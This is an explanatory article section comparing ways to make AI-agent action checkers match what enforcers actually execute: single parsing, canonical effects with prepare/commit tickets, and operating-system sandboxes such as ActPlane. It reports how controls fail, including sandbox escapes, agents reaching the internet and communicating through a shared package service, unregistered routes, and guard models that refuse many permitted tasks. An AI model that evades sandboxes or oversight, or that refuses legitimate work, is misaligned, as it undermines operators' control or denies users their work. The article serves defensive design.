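LEANGUARD avoids one possible mismatch by running the same definitions that its proofs describe. Designers can remove others by having fewer programs interpret an action before it happens. The checker can check the exact object that the enforcer will execute, or the system can convert requests from every interface into one description of their effect. A third design uses the operating system to limit the damage when a checker misreads a command.

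### Deciding on the object that will run

In most of the flaws described so far, the checker computed *c(x)* and another program computed *e(x)* from the same text. Suppose instead that a single parser *p* turns the text into a structure *p(x)*, which the checker judges and the enforcer carries out without going back to the text.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, among others, cites prepared statements in database programming as a precedent for this approach. An application first sends the database a command with gaps in it, and the database parses the command. The application then sends the missing values, which the database treats only as data, so they can't become part of the command.

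In the office that clears out dated records, a gateway could parse 03/07/2026 once, as 3 July, and pass the year, month and day to the checker and the database as separate numbers. The database would then delete the July records that the checker approved. If the agent had meant 7 March, the database would delete the wrong records, but this would not be a miss because the policy allows their deletion. A single parser therefore guards against policy violations even when it misreads a request, but it doesn't protect the person who made the request from the mistake.

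Li's ShellPlan applies this idea to shell commands by starting programs directly from the plan it checked. The position paper also mentions CaMeL, which runs a model's plan through an interpreter that enforces the policy. The interpreter is both checker and enforcer, so no second program has to read the plan.

The object also has to be complete when the checker judges it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this a rule of EBL-Core, a specification for deciding whether an AI system's proposed action may run. In the paper's example, a user asks for a transfer of at most 10,000 USDC, a digital currency, to an approved recipient. The checker judges one transfer of 7,500 USDC, with the recipient, network and maximum fee already filled in. If any of these details changes afterwards, the transfer needs a new decision.

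The main objection to parsing input only once is that designers rarely control every component that handles it. Many tools accept only text, and a structure has to be converted to text before it is sent to another machine, which then parses it again. Even a program that receives its exact arguments interprets them by its own conventions. Parsing once therefore removes mismatches only up to the last component that accepts the parsed structure.

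### Judging what an action does

A checker can receive the right object and still judge it by its wording. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that this confuses two kinds of harm. A filter can learn to recognise a threatening message because the harm is in its content, but a deletion call contains nothing harmful, and whether it does harm depends on what the user authorised. An action *a* goes too far when the authority it uses, *auth(a)*, is not contained in the authority the user granted, *A*. It also matters whether the instruction came from the user or from planted text.

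Li and Zhao cite earlier studies in which models trained to reject planted instructions failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. The trained models also still carried out harmful requests that lacked the expected wording. Models without this training often used more authority than a task needed, partly because broad tools tend to require fewer arguments than narrow ones.

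Li and Zhao would therefore put a separate program between the model and its tools. It would compare each action with the permissions the user granted, then permit the action, narrow it or refer it to a person. Narrowing is useful because a refusal stops the whole task. If the office's agent tried to delete every record from 2026, the program could limit the deletion to records dated 1 June or later.

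They claim that training cannot teach a model to judge authority, but they assume that the model never receives the grant. The best guard models in Jing and colleagues' tests made no errors on the written scenarios when given evidence of who had authorised each operation. One of them later refused many permitted requests, so a fixed comparison is still preferable where possible. But the results are stronger evidence for giving the checker the grant than for keeping models out of the decision.

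Computing *auth(a)* is a harder problem. Before making the comparison that Li and Zhao call mechanical, the checker has to work out what the action will do, which is the same task as computing *c(x)*. This may be easy for a deletion call with a typed date but impossible for a script without running it. Li and Zhao also leave open how to specify the user's grant for an open-ended task, and what delay and false-block rate would be acceptable with a large set of tools.

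The checker doesn't need to predict what a tool will do if the tool can show the effect before making it permanent. The office's database could begin the deletion as a transaction, which it can still undo, and send the checker the list of selected records. The checker would compare the dates stored in those records with 1 June, so it would catch the records from 7 March no matter how any program had read 03/07/2026. This doesn't work for a tool that can neither preview nor reverse its actions, such as one that sends email immediately.

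### One description for every interface

An agent can often cause the same effect in several ways. It might delete a record by pressing a button, typing a command, calling a web service, running a script or using an MCP tool. If each interface has its own checker, the checkers can disagree. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, convert all five kinds of request into canonical effects, which describe in a standard form what an action does. The policy applies to the effect, regardless of the interface.

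Their protocol starts with an inventory of routes, which the operator prepares before the agent runs. A route is one way of causing one kind of effect. To find the routes, the operator starts at the sink, the place where the change becomes permanent, and works back to every entry point that leads there. Every route must pass through a checkpoint. To verify this, a program removes the checkpoint from a map of the routes and confirms that no entry point can still reach its sink.

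When the agent makes a request, a normalizer written for that route converts it into an effect with ten fields, including the person or program acting, the operation, the resource, the recipient and the quantity. The normalizer must write out any default values, and it rejects requests that lack a required field.

If the policy allows the effect, the protocol issues a prepare ticket, which records approval of one action. The ticket identifies the request, the effect, the user's grant, the route and the current state of the resource. It also contains a fingerprint of the actions already taken, because two permitted actions can combine into a forbidden one. For example, an agent could read a confidential file through one interface and send its contents to an outsider through another.

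The agent then presents the ticket at the sink for a second check, called the commit. The protocol normalizes the request again and compares the effect, the route and the current state with the ticket. If somebody has changed the record since the approval, the protocol rejects the action and the agent must prepare it again. Zhu and Wang require the comparison and the action to happen as one indivisible step, so that nothing can change between them.

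Finally, the sink returns a receipt describing the change, and a matching receipt confirms the action. If no valid receipt arrives, the protocol reports the outcome as indeterminate, because the sink may have acted before the connection failed. An agent that treated a lost receipt as a refusal might make the same payment twice. To prevent this, each request has a key that works only once, even if the agent switches to another interface.

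#### Why equal decisions need separate tickets

Suppose the office's agent gets approval to delete a record through a web form, then presents the ticket on the command line. Both requests have the same canonical effect, so the policy must give them the same decision. The protocol still cancels the ticket, does not delete the record, and requires the agent to prepare the command as a new action.

The approval depended on how the form's software read the request, which defaults it applied and which sink it would reach. The command might have a different default, such as deleting the record's attachments too. If the ten fields don't mention attachments, the two deletions look the same in them. With a shared ticket, approval of the smaller deletion would then authorise the larger one.

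With a new ticket, the approval belongs to the route that will run, and the log shows that the agent changed routes. But the command's normalizer would still leave out the attachments. To fix that error, the office would have to include attachments in the canonical effect.

#### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang tested 12 families of effects, such as deleting a document or granting access to a file. Each family had five interfaces, for a total of 60 routes. They ran 1,732 scenarios through two versions of the surrounding software, producing 3,464 traces. Of these, 960 ended in a committed action, 2,312 in a denial, and 192 in an action committed after the agent had switched routes and prepared again. All outcomes matched the specification.

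They also worked out how simpler designs would have handled the scenarios. A shared policy for canonical effects, without the ticket's other checks, would have been right in 1,440 of the 1,732 scenarios (83%). It would have missed 96 route switches, 96 changes of state and 100 forbidden combinations. These totals depend on how many scenarios of each kind the researchers wrote, so they show what each check is for but not how often an operator would need it.

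In another test, Zhu and Wang introduced 720 faults into the normalizers' work. For each route, they removed each of the ten fields in turn, changed the name of the command or tool, and changed the type of request. The protocol rejected all 720 faulty versions, but none contained a plausible wrong value. The test would not detect a normalizer that filled in every field but read 3 July as 7 March.

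The test requests were also already structured. The normalizers don't parse free-form shell commands, the source of many published flaws. Zhu and Wang advise operators to offer scripts only as restricted operations or leave them outside the protocol. Their proofs assume that each normalizer correctly describes what its sink will do.

The guarantees cover only registered routes, so they don't apply if an agent finds a route nobody listed, and guardscope's analysis suggests this can happen easily. Zhu and Wang have not released their code or traces and report no timings, so other researchers can't repeat the tests or estimate the delay for each action.

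#### The same input, the same decision and reason

Converting requests to a canonical form helps only if every checker then treats that form alike. EBL-Core makes this a requirement. If *B₁* and *B₂* are two complete inputs under the same version of the specification, with decisions *d₁* and *d₂* and main reasons *r₁* and *r₂*, then

*Canon(B₁)* = *Canon(B₂)* implies *d₁* = *d₂* and *r₁* = *r₂*.

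A complete input includes the proposed action, the user's instruction in structured form, the policies, the evidence, the context and the time. The checker may not use anything else, such as its own clock or a language model's unrecorded judgement. A guard model could still contribute if the system recorded its verdict as evidence before the decision.

Requiring a checker and an enforcer to agree on the reason for a decision, as well as the decision itself, exposes more disagreements. Wu and colleagues wrote one program to make decisions and another to recompute them. Both denied an action with an empty target, but one treated it as malformed and the other as inconsistent with the user's instruction. EBL-Core lists the possible failures in a fixed order, and the checker has to report the first that applies.

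After Wu and colleagues aligned the programs, both gave the expected decision and reason on all 34 test inputs. But the tests covered only one kind of financial transfer, and the two programs share the code that produces the canonical form. An error in that code could cause both to give wrong results, as with Oathpost's engines.

### Limits in the operating system

The designs above all need a program to interpret the request correctly at some point. A sandbox doesn't interpret the request, so a misread command still fails if it needs anything outside the sandbox. NVIDIA advises operators to block writes outside the workspace and to restrict network connections to a short list of approved destinations. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, announced three prototypes that run every command from the coding agents Claude Code, Codex or Pi in a Linux sandbox, with access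 only to the folders and hosts the user allows.

The office could enforce its rule this way if it kept its records as files. It would put those dated before 1 June in a separate folder and give the agent read-only access to it. If the agent then tried to delete the records of 7 March by mistake, the deletion would fail, whatever caused the mistake. This works because the rule now matches a folder boundary. Somebody would have to move files whenever the cut-off changed, and the arrangement wouldn't help if all the records were in one database that the agent could write to.

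#### Missing context

Many policies don't match any such boundary. The operating system handles system calls, a program's requests to open a file, start another program or use the network. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, notes that the operating system's kernel has no access to the user's original request or the session's context. *ClawLess* (2026) adds that the same system call may need different permissions depending on its arguments.

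*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,361 policies in the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. About 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style (for example, explaining a change before making it), which an operating system cannot observe. Checking another 38% required a program to inspect file contents. Only 29% could be decided from a single event, such as a command or a network connection, and 16% depended on several events, such as running the tests before saving a change.

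Even a policy about observable events may leave out the details needed to enforce it. For example, "Run the full test suite" means different commands in different projects. Of the 1,127 policies that a system could observe in some way, 26% were specific enough to enforce as written. Another 64% needed information about the project and 9% about the current task.

To supply this information, ActPlane, the kernel control in guardscope's test runs, relies on an agent that has read the project to write the concrete rules. The kernel then enforces them and tracks which programs and files have influenced one another, so a rule can depend on earlier events. An operator can also load rules before the agent starts, and the agent can't weaken those.

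Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 prepared sequences of coding work, of which 114 broke a rule and 76 complied. They counted a violation as corrected only if the agent went on to comply:

| Control | Violations corrected (of 114) | Compliant sequences wrongly disrupted (of 76) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Language model that judges tool calls | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns applied to tool calls | 38 | 28 |
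| Data-flow tracking between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane with explanations | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane detected about three-quarters of the violations with or without explanations. Without explanations, the agent received only a generic error, as it would from an ordinary sandbox, and usually failed to correct its behaviour. The kernel may still have stopped some of those violations, so the figure of 27 probably understates the protection. With explanations, 17 of the 18 wrongful disruptions came from rules that were too broad, so moving enforcement into the kernel did not remove errors in translating the policy.

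#### Programs and services outside the sandbox

*Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reported that trusted programs outside a sandbox may act on files that an agent wrote inside it. Operators should therefore treat those files as untrusted input and check them before another program uses them.

Services that several sandboxes share need similar care. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents gained internet access during internal training and evaluation, even though the company had restricted their direct connections. A service that supplied software packages could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. Agents in separate sandboxes also communicated by writing to the service. The position paper argues that the security boundary has to include such services and other indirect paths.

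#### Combining a sandbox with a checker

*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes a way to give the kernel more context. Before a tool starts, a checker uses the agent's identity, the source of its input and the tool's declared needs to produce a list of permitted system calls. The kernel applies that list to the tool and any programs it starts. This stops a tool from doing more than the checker approved, but if the checker interpreted the action incorrectly, the kernel would enforce the wrong list.

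*ContractWarden* (2026) instead has the kernel protect only a small set of assets, under limits that a person has authorised. Controls in the agent's own software can apply the more detailed rules. This fixed boundary is less flexible, but it protects better against misread commands because it doesn't depend on the checker's interpretation.

### Costs and shared points of failure

| | Judge the object that will run | Use one canonical effect | Limit access through the operating system |
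|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Tools have to accept structured requests | Every route needs a normalizer, and changes to routes require a new inventory | Someone has to set up and maintain the limits |
| Coverage | Tools that act on the parsed structure | Registered routes | All programs in the sandbox, but mainly rules about files, programs and networks |
| Likely false blocks | Requests the parser does not support | Actions whose route or state has changed since approval | Legitimate work that needs another folder or host |
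| Shared component | The parser | The canonical form and the checkpoint | The operating system and any shared services |

None of these studies tests all three designs on the same tasks, so their false-block rates aren't comparable. A strict parser hinders some agents more than others, as the ShellPlan tests showed. For canonical effects, the work grows with the number of effects times the number of interfaces. The slowdown is clearest for enforcement in the operating system, where ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of a typical agent workload with 32 rules and at most 8.4% to that of a demanding software build with up to 100 rules.

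A fault in the shared component also has different consequences in each design. If the single parser misreads a date, the checker still evaluates the deletion that will take place, but if a normalizer misreads it, the checker may approve one deletion while the sink performs another. An operator can reduce that risk by building the final request from the canonical effect, so that the sink never reads the original. A misread date doesn't change a sandbox's limits, which makes a sandbox more independent of the checker than a second program that parses the same text. But a fault in the sandbox itself can expose everything it was protecting.

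An office with one deletion tool could start with a typed date, a preview of the selected records and read-only storage for the protected ones. An inventory of routes becomes worthwhile when agents can change the same records through several interfaces. The office would then need to keep the inventory current and restrict agents' access to unregistered routes.
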